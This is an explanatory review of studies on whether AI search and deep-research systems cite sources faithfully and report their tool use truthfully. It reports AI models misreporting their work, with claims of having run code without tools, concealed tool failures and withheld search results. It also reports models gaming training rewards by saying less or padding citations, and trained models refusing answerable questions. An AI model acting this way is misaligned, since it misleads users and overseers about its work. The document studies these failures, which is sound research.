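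Tracing attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The tracing method also exaggerates the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation attached to it, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. Some inventions did pass through intact, including a claim that a searcher made up and both the researcher and the orchestrator repeated.

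About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's errors were also mostly citation problems, and some of its citations pointed to its own internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit did much worse. Its cited sources supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed support, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations, often a precise but invented statistic attached to a real source.

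Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the underlying model explains this pattern better than the number of agents does. TrajectoryKit uses one fairly small model throughout. The other two systems use their strongest models for the orchestrator and weaker ones for the reading, presumably to save money. If that explanation is right, these two systems are using weaker models for the step where inventions most often enter.

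Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to improve its citations. Giving the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change lowered the overall quality of the reports. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so those gains are less certain than the gain in precision from using excerpts.

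### How much of each source the model sees

Agents often see only the beginning of a source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) examines how much this matters for a model small enough to run on a laptop. Chaganti took 63 recent research papers, mostly about language technology, and had the model write a cited brief on the subject of each one. The model was expected to find the papers in the original's reference list.

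When the model saw 400 characters of each retrieved source, the sources it cited supported 45% of its cited claims. At 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words, they supported 58%, with most of the improvement coming by 800 characters. A 400-character extract usually shows what a paper is about but not what it found, so the model probably filled in the rest. Agents that rely on search-result previews, which were 500 characters long in the experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, may have the same problem.

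However long the extracts were, the model cited about 40% of the papers it should have. Chaganti's combined score, which multiplies this share by the share of supported claims, rose only from 0.18 to 0.22 as the extracts got longer.

Chaganti also ran the test with the right papers supplied. The share of supported claims then rose from 37% to 58%, the same final level as with ordinary retrieval. So a brief may be based on the wrong papers even when its citations support its claims, and a reader who follows every link won't discover what is missing.

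Longer extracts also helped when a second model judged the results. But even with 1,500-character extracts, the sources did not support 42% of the cited claims, and more than half of the sentences had no citation. Chaganti notes that earlier work found the opposite effect when models received full pages, because the extra text made it harder to attribute claims correctly. The best length is probably between a preview and a whole document, and it may be much longer for a large model than for this one.

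### Scores on a supplied document

Researchers can also measure misreading by giving the model a document instead of search access. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind, called FACTS Grounding. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (around 24,000 words), such as a request to summarise the complications reported in a study of older mothers. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models mark each response, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. They also fail responses that are too vague to answer the request, since a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing.

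The leaderboard includes a separate test in which models have to search for answers to difficult short questions. These are some models' scores on both tests, in percent.

| Model | Supplied document | Own search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

A model that is better at searching isn't always more faithful to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on search but five points lower on keeping to a document. OpenAI's o3 found the answer to three-quarters of the search questions but wrote a fully supported response only about a third of the time.

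The low scores look worse than they are because a single unsupported claim makes a whole response fail. If a response makes 20 claims and each independently has a 98.5% chance of being supported, the chance that all of them are supported is 0.985 to the power of 20, or about 74%, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The stricter measure still matters for readers of long reports because it shows how often a report contains at least one claim that its source doesn't support.

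The choice of judge models also changes the scores considerably. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently from the earlier version of the test, which used the same requests but older judges. Even the newer judges agree only moderately with human raters.

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That is barely above Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, although the same newsletter shows that search scores were still rising. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the best current models may score higher.

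Vectara, a company that has tracked unsupported statements in model summaries since 2023, uses different tests. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces its FaithJudge method, which shows the judge model examples of human-marked errors before it grades a new response. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. Vectara also runs a harder summary test on a private set of articles, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. These rates can't be compared directly with the FACTS scores because the documents, tasks and judges differ. But both sets of results show that models still add to or contradict a document they have been given, even when they don't have to search for anything else.

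### When sound pages disagree

None of these scores measures whether a model reports that its sources disagree. Hirsch and colleagues' procedure collects only the passages that support a sentence. If one page gives 7% and another gives 12%, an agent can report 12% with a correct citation, never mention the other page, and pass every check. FACTS Grounding avoids the problem by supplying a single document or a set of reviews.

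When pages differ, the honest answer depends on why. If they differ only because one is older, the model can use the newer figure and perhaps mention the change. If they count different things, as may be true of the conflicting figures for Indian merchant sailors, the model should state which count it is using. If they disagree about the same fact, the model should report both claims and explain which it finds more convincing, if either.

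Xiao and Yu's experiment showed that current models differ greatly in how often they report a disagreement. In MS-Agent, the notes searchers write include a field for contradicting evidence, which is a sensible safeguard. But the field only helps the reader if the disagreement appears in the final report, and a sentence-by-sentence check can't show whether it does.

Models usually read a page correctly when a short question can be answered from a single good page, which supports the defenders of search. The critics have a stronger case on long reports, because agents that combine many pages often add to them or lose track of which source supports what, and the finished report gives the reader little sign of where this happened. It is unclear whether combining sources is hard in itself or whether current systems leave it to models that are too weak. Researchers could find out by running one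 deep research system with the same strong model in every role, varying only how many pages each agent has to summarise at once, and having people check the sentences against the full pages. Better models would be enough if the error rate stayed low as the number of pages grew, but if it rose steeply, designers would have to give the agent that writes the report the original text.

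## Whether citations and reports of tool use show what the model did

Readers who see a link beside a sentence usually assume that the page exists, that it supports the sentence, and that the model got the sentence from it. They can check the first two assumptions by opening and reading the page, but this won't confirm the third, because an answer written from memory with a supporting page attached looks the same as one drawn from that page.

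*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also distinguishes whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim. It adds a third test of whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose. A model that accurately cites an expired guideline fails this third test.

Assistants with tools also describe their own work. Sentences such as "I ran the code" or "I found no reports of this" are claims about what the log contains.

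### Whether the page exists

Models without search often invented web addresses. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five models medical questions and requested sources for each answer. For the four models with no web access, only 40–70% of the addresses led to a working page. The researchers looked up a sample of the broken addresses in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. For each model, the archive had copies of at most 6.5% of the sampled addresses, so the models had probably made up most of the others.

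GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem, and working links are now normal. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked.

Invented references still appear in published biomedical papers. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers published since 2023. The audit found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 890. The rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023, most sharply from mid-2024. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the fakes were on topic and correctly formatted, and they named real researchers. The timing suggests that AI writing tools contributed, but it doesn't prove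 that a model wrote any particular reference.

### Whether the page supports the claim

Support has been the weaker point since the first audits. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested each of four generative search engines with 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that annotators found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines that copied closely from a page cited it accurately but often included material the user didn't need.

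Medical answers had similar problems. Wu and colleagues' pipeline, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to write questions from medical web pages and to split each model's answer into single statements. It then compares every statement with every source the answer cites. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. The preprint's method counts a statement as supported if any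 source in the answer supports it, even one cited for something else. A reader who checks only the link nearest each statement would probably find support less often.

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and deep research systems through their public websites in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5, the judge model, compared each statement with each listed source. Its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

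Citation precision, which the study calls citation accuracy, was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The other deep research systems fell between these two. So how a company builds its product may affect citation precision as much as which model it uses. Some products also listed many sources they never cited. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited, so its source list is a poor guide to what the answer is based on.

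The study's figures for unsupported statements are harder to trust. They range from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's, yet 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. The 97.5% covers only statements that the judge classed as relevant to the question, so both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements it classed as irrelevant. The judge did class over three-quarters of Perplexity's statements as irrelevant, which seems implausible for a report written to answer the question. The researchers also couldn't open about 15% of the pages, so some statements may have had support that the judge never saw.

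Onweller and colleagues scored three things for each citation in their reports: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. These are the results for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
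| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicked one of GPT-5.4's links and skimmed the page would nearly always be reassured, but about half the time the page did not support the claim it was cited for.

The scoring treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that cites a page only for the last sentence of a paragraph can be marked down for every earlier one. The sample seems smaller than described. The paper gives 130 research questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30 exactly. With only 30 questions, small differences between models would mean little.

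Searching more made the pages that models cited less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, the pages it cited supported 78.6% of the claims. This share fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. At least 92% of the cited pages were on topic throughout.

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, which fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents make many more mistakes when they combine pages. But an agent with more material probably also writes longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support, so overload may not be the whole explanation. Either way, a long list of sources is weak evidence of careful work.

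These studies can't show whether citations have improved since 2023, because one counts sentences, another counts statements and two count citations, and a deep research report is a harder task than a paragraph from Bing Chat. But unsupported citations were common in every kind of system tested.

### How a page gets attached to an answer from memory

Even if every citation fully supported its statement, that would not show that the model got its answer from the cited sources. Liu told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, in a discussion of his audit, that "it's not clear how often these models directly rely on what was retrieved".

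*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes post-rationalization, in which a model answers without using the retrieved documents and then cites them anyway. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Germany, the retrieved documents might include one that names Berlin as the capital and one about Berlin's nightlife. The model can write "Berlin" from its training alone and then cite the first document, which happens to agree. It might also cite the second merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

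Some systems are designed to write an answer first and then search for pages to cite, so the citations can't show where the answer came from. In others, the model writes the citation markers along with the text, so it may have relied on the cited pages, but didn't necessarily.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find what triggers a citation. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to start a citation.

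Much of the effect came from the word "Uganda". When the same name appeared in both the document and the question, early parts of the network marked it as a match, and later parts used that mark to determine whether the model cited the document. The model's internal state at the point of the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, while the answers stayed about as accurate.

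So in this model, deciding to cite is at least partly separate from working out the answer. The experiment tested one model on one-sentence documents, and mostly examined whether to cite at all, which is a simpler decision than choosing which of many pages to cite.

### Planting words in the wrong page

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the passages it cites by changing the passages it was given. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, and gave it questions that people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer they took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A model that cites the passage it got its answer from should ignore the added phrase.

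When Command R+ repeated the phrase in its new answer, it often didn't cite the altered passage. It cited the passage 12% of the time when it came from an unrelated document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking a real basis. That figure comes from one condition of a test in which every trial was designed to elicit a post-rationalized citation, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The test also covered only one model and one set of questions. The phrases were usually two to four tokens long, and the altered passages did contain them, though without evidence to support them.

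Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They counted how often a model cited the altered passage, then subtracted how often it would have cited that passage anyway, to isolate the effect of the planted words.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Qwen2.5-7B had cited all of these passages before they were altered, and it cited the altered versions 79–90% of the time, counting any citation of the passage. The planted words therefore reduced the citations, if anything, though the 79–90% rate would look damning without the control.

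The control rate is zero for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, and the result still holds. The citation moved to the altered passage for about 13% of claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

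This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may well have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and then cited the wrong passage. Either way, the citation misleads the reader about the source, but the causes are different.

### Changing the fact on the page

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to testing whether a model answers from memory. They had a model answer a question from five retrieved passages and picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, it had used its memory, because the passages no longer contained that number.

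Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 1037, but it cited two passages that had been altered to say 1866, so the citation did not show where the answer came from. On another question, the model followed the altered text and said that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. That date is wrong, but the citation accurately shows its source.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages. Readers therefore can't rely on missing citations to identify answers from memory.

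The rates depend heavily on how far the planted date was from the correct one. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory for the two models that Abbas and colleagues tested at every distance.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A model that sees a date off by 150 years may read the passage, judge it wrong and answer from memory. That is sensible, and its only fault is citing the passage anyway. The smallest change therefore gives the fairest estimate of how often a model ignores a page it has no reason to doubt.

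The larger Qwen model sometimes did better than either outcome the test allowed for. In 140 of its records, about a quarter, it gave the date from the passages, added the date it remembered and warned that the source might be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once. Luo and colleagues argue that models should disclose conflicts this way.

Small details of the method can greatly change the results. Abbas and colleagues at first altered the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The majority vote of people who checked a sample of 120 answers matched the automatic labels about 83% of the time.

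Most citation audits would miss these cases in ordinary use. If a model remembers a true date and then picks a page that gives the same date, an audit that checks whether the page supports the answer will pass the citation. Abbas and colleagues also ran four automatic support checkers on their altered passages, and none could reliably tell which answers came from memory. This doesn't quite prove, as they claim, that support checks can't detect the problem in principle. The altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a competent checker should have detected the mismatch, but these seem to have missed a changed number. The argument from ordinary use is still sound because it doesn't depend on the checkers' results.

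Changing a page also can't fully show what happens when the page is unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. When the page and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer, so it may make no sense to ask which one the model relied on. All of these tests used small open models or one from 2024. The rising rates within the Qwen family suggest that larger models, which remember more, might rely on memory more often, but tests on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer can't confirm that.

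### Whether an unused source is a dishonest one

If a model writes a claim from memory and then adds a link to a real page that fully supports it, one can reasonably call this either dishonest or harmless.

The case against the model is that a citation is partly a statement about where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues define "provenance honesty" as the share of claims whose origin a system presents truthfully, and by this definition the link is false even though the page supports the claim. A page that the model chose because it supports the answer is also weaker evidence than a page that could have changed the answer.

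A citation is weaker evidence for an answer when the model searched for a page that agreed with it than when the model opened a good page without regard to its answer, though the reader sees the same link in both cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's memory is right 80% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right start at 4 to 1. If it searches for a page that agrees, it finds one for 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, since the web contains plenty of errors. The odds for an answer with a supporting page are then 0.80 × 0.95 to 0.20 × 0.40, or 9.5 to 1, which is about 90%. If it instead opens one good page without regard to its answer, suppose the page agrees with 90% of its right answers and only 5% of its wrong ones. The odds after agreement are then 0.80 × 0.90 to 0.20 × 0.05, or 72 to 1, which is about 99%.

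In the model's defense, readers use citations to check claims, and a supporting page lets them do that wherever the claim came from. A doctor who has known a drug's maximum dose for twenty years will still look up a reference to put in a report, and nobody thinks the doctor is lying. If the model read the page and would have changed its answer if the page had contradicted it, the page also served as a check on the answer.

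That last condition seems to be the right test. A link that means "this page confirms it" is honest if the model read the page and was prepared to change its answer if the page contradicted it. A link under a heading such as "sources used" makes the stronger claim that the model drew its answer from the page, which is false if the model used only its memory. The Seljuk answer fails even the more lenient standard, because the cited passages gave a different date and the model didn't mention it. Companies could fix much of the problem by labelling pages that confirm an answer differently from pages that supplied it, if their systems could tell the two apart. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for doing so, and even the best was too inaccurate to act on.

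### Claims about what a tool did

A false report of tool use is easier to define, because the model either ran the code or didn't, and the log records which. A model without tool or search access has few occasions to make this kind of false report, but it sometimes can. Halstead and Westover describe models that sometimes claim to have done tasks beyond their abilities. In their example, the user gives OpenAI's o3-mini a piece of code, asks for the result, and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written.

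o3-mini is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Halstead and Westover argue that with older models one can't easily tell whether such a claim is confusion, a wish to please or deliberate deception, but that the reasoning of these newer models often shows them intending to deceive. They suspect that OpenAI's training method may produce this behaviour, and they also propose other explanations. Reasoning text can't settle the question of intent, but the user gets a false account either way.

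Access to tools makes a model's claims to have used them more believable. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI models, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. A ChatGPT user would have little reason to doubt this, because some versions of ChatGPT can run code. A number is also more persuasive when the model says it computed it, much as an assertion is more persuasive with a citation.

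In its safety tests for GPT-5, OpenAI gave models tasks but deliberately broke a tool or left out something they needed, then checked whether they admitted the problem. The experimenters knew in advance that the tool would return nothing useful, so they didn't have to guess what the model believed. GPT-5's reasoning model concealed such problems less often than o3 did.

A rate from a test like this applies only to sessions where something has gone wrong. If a tool failed in one session out of 50 and the model hid a tenth of those failures, one session in 500 would contain a hidden failure. The user in that session would have no way of knowing unless the product displayed the error.

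"I found nothing" is harder to judge than "I ran the code", because it can be literally true after a single careless search and still leave the user believing that the model searched thoroughly. An honest report of a failed search would state how far the search went, for example that the model tried two queries and opened no pages.

A model can also mislead by leaving out something it found. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case in which the model withheld search results from the user. Every sentence and citation in such an answer can be accurate, so none of the measures of support would reveal the omission. The changed-page test wouldn't either, because it starts from facts that appear in the answer.

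Leaving out some search results is normal, since a search returns far more than anyone wants to read. It becomes dishonest when the omitted result would have changed the user's view of the answer and the model had some reason to recognise this. A model might have a good motive for omitting a page, such as suspecting that someone planted it. It can instead mention the page and explain its doubts, so the user can decide.

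False reports of tool use are in one respect the easiest of these problems to fix, because anyone with the log can check whether a model opened a page, whereas finding out whether it relied on the page requires an experiment on the model. A company could compare each statement about a tool with the log before showing the answer, or show users which pages the model opened and which tools returned errors.

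The evidence favours critics of search who doubt that a citation proves a claim. A working link now shows that a page exists, but in recent tests the page often failed to support the claim, even with strong models. There is less evidence on whether models rely on the pages they cite. Citations misstated where an answer came from at rates of roughly 1% to 16% in small models, but the rate in current assistants is unknown. A developer could test both citations and reports of tool use by taking a large sample of real sessions with a current assistant, comparing everything the model wrote about its tools with the logs, and rerunning the answers with one plausible detail changed on each cited page. If the new answers nearly always adopted the changed detail or openly disputed it, and the statements about tools matched the logs, readers could take citations and reports of tool use as fair records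 of what the model did.

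## Training models to use sources faithfully

Training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high scores, called rewards. If only correct answers earn a reward, training does not favour honest citations. The search agents in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment were trained with that reward, and they moved citations to planted words about as often as the model they were trained from. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding other things, such as quotations that people find convincing, refusals when the documents hold no answer, and answers that no retrieved page contradicts. Most of these rewards have improved the kind of faithfulness they measure, but most also let models score well easily, usually by answering less or citing more.

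### Quotations that people accept

DeepMind's GopherCite is an early example, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The researchers prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to answer questions from Google results and add a quotation from one of the pages. Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained Gopher on answers that passed both checks. They also trained a smaller reward model on about 33,000 comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then used its scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that score well.

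Raters accepted both the answer and the quotation for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. These figures are for the version of the model that did best on each set. Much of this performance came from choosing among multiple answers. On the short questions, the model scored 50% before reinforcement learning and 61% after it, but the earlier version reached 80% by writing 64 answers and returning the one with the highest reward.

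GopherCite learned to answer every question, and a separate rule replaced its answer with "I don't know" when that answer's reward score fell below a threshold. Declining about 30% of questions raised the share of good answers among the rest from 80% to 90% on the short questions and from 67% to 80% on the others.

GopherCite's software forced every quotation to match its page word for word, which ruled out invented quotations but not misleading ones. Like the raters, the reward model saw the quotation without the rest of the page, so a quotation that stopped just before an important exception could still score well. GopherCite also wrote its answer before choosing the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation showed why the model had given that answer. A page can also support a false answer, so the model did not become more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set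 of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Citations and refusals

In preference training, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model, without a separate reward model, to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built 19,000 such pairs for a method called Trust-Align. They fine-tuned a small Llama model, collected its mistakes and used the worst of them as the rejected answers. There were five kinds of mistake: inaccurate answers, answers the documents couldn't support, needless refusals, unnecessary citations and citations that didn't support their claim. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by combining the correct claims with the right citations. When the documents were insufficient, the preferred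 answer was a refusal.

The table compares results for Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions with those of FRONT, an earlier way of training models to cite, which answered at least 99% of the questions in each set. The last column is calculated from the published refusal scores.

| Question set | Citation F1, FRONT → Trust-Align | Documents held an answer | Trust-Align model answered | Answerable questions it refused |
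|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 66 → 88 | 64% | 56% | 32% |
| QAMPARI | 20 → 59 | 30% | 22% | 50% |
| ELI5 | 45 → 50 | 21% | 16% | 65% |

Citations improved on all three sets, but the model also refused to answer between a third and two-thirds of the answerable questions. Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support even one claim in the reference answer, so the model may have refused some questions because the documents contained little evidence. The refusals are a problem for honesty as well as usefulness because they typically say that the model couldn't find an answer in the search results, which is false if the answer is there.

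The refusals did depend on the training data. When Song and colleagues removed all the unanswerable questions from it, the same model answered every question in ASQA. Joren and colleagues' failure to make Mistral abstain more therefore doesn't show that training can't teach a model to abstain. The model learned to refuse about as well from ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers as it did from the pairs, but training on the pairs raised citation F1 on ASQA from 81 to 88.

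Trust-Align treats any use of memory as an error, which suits an assistant restricted to vetted documents better than one that searches the open web.

### A reward the model computes for itself

Human ratings and GPT-4's answers cost money, and neither reveals which text the model relied on. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, take the reward from the model's own probabilities. The model writes a sentence and cites some lines of a long document. The researchers then measure how probable that same sentence would have been with the cited lines removed, and with only the cited lines kept:

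reward = log p(sentence | only the cited text) − log p(sentence | everything except the cited text)

This score is the sum of two measurements. The first is how far the sentence's log probability falls when the cited text is removed from the document, which shows whether the citation was necessary. The second is how close the log probability stays to its original value when only the cited text is kept, which shows whether the citation was sufficient. Both measurements use the log probability given the full document as the baseline, so that term cancels in the sum.

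In a made-up example, the sentence has a probability of 20% given only the cited lines and 0.2% without them. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 100, which is about 4.6. If the model had cited irrelevant lines, the probabilities might be reversed, and the reward would then be −4.6.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. Its citation F1 averaged 73.8 over five sets of questions about long documents. Sampling ten citations for each sentence and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and doing both gave 79.1. Training barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

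SelfCite comes closer than the other methods to rewarding a truthful account of where a sentence came from, but it has gaps. If the model already knows the fact, removing the cited text barely changes the probability of the sentence, so a good citation and a useless one earn similar rewards. If two passages state the same fact, removing one leaves the other in the context, so the model earns a higher reward by citing both. The evaluation used GPT-4o to check whether the cited text supported each sentence, so the higher scores don't show that the model relied on that text more often.

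### One contradiction and the answer scores zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use retrieved pages only to mark answers. The model being trained never sees them, so it learns to be more careful when it answers from memory. One round of training works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a real user's prompt.
2. For each answer, software picks the eight most relevant extracts from web pages saved for that prompt.
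3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions between the extracts and the answer as a whole.
4. An answer with no contradiction earns 1, and any other answer earns 0.
5. The training process compares each reward with the average for that prompt, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers above the average more likely.

An answer about Bob Marley's museum that is right on nine points but gives the wrong opening year gets a reward of 0. If the model writes eight answers and two pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two passing answers get normalized scores of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Now suppose seven answers contain an error and the eighth is "I don't know". The eighth passes because no page contradicts it, so training makes only that answer more likely. Chen and colleagues didn't have to write examples of abstention,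 because the model could already produce them and the reward reinforced them.

With Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two test sets. Biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about both famous and obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while the model abstained on 55%. Correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of the total, based on its published accuracy on attempted questions. When told to guess anyway, the model did as well as before, so it hadn't lost any knowledge.

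These are large gains in honesty for a model without search. The experiment didn't test whether the same training would make a model more careful about pages it has just read.

### Scoring well by saying less or citing more

The all-or-nothing reward can encourage empty answers, since an empty answer contradicts nothing. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model counteracts this. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty at 0.001 in one experiment, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Their main run with the 8-billion-parameter model also used 0.001 without a similar collapse, perhaps because they stopped training whenever performance on any general test dropped by more than 10%. Anyone using the method therefore needs to watch for uninformative answers.

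Models can exploit a reward that gives partial credit in a different way, by adding safe claims to outweigh false ones. VeriScore, another reward in the comparison, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9. Adding ten safe, trivial claims raises the score to 19 out of 20, or 0.95, without correcting the error. Models trained on VeriScore did add irrelevant facts and become vaguer. AlpacaEval estimates how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of a reference model. Qwen3-8B's score on it fell from 54.7 to 42.2 after training on VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

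Hedging is harder to measure. A page can hardly contradict the statement that a museum "may have opened in the 1980s", even if the model has no reason to doubt the date. Chen and colleagues counted outright abstentions, which don't show how often a model hedged without cause. The reward also doesn't penalize a false claim that no retrieved page mentions. This doesn't seem to explain the results, because the error rate still fell in the final tests, which required evidence to support each claim.

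A model trained to improve its citations can learn mainly to make them longer. The highest-reward citations in SelfCite were slightly longer than average, and when a model was trained on them without correction, its average citation on HotpotQA grew from 84 to 153 tokens and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad, and precision rose to 82.3%. But when they used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens even with the padding, and nearly all the improvement in F1 disappeared.

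### Practice with misleading pages

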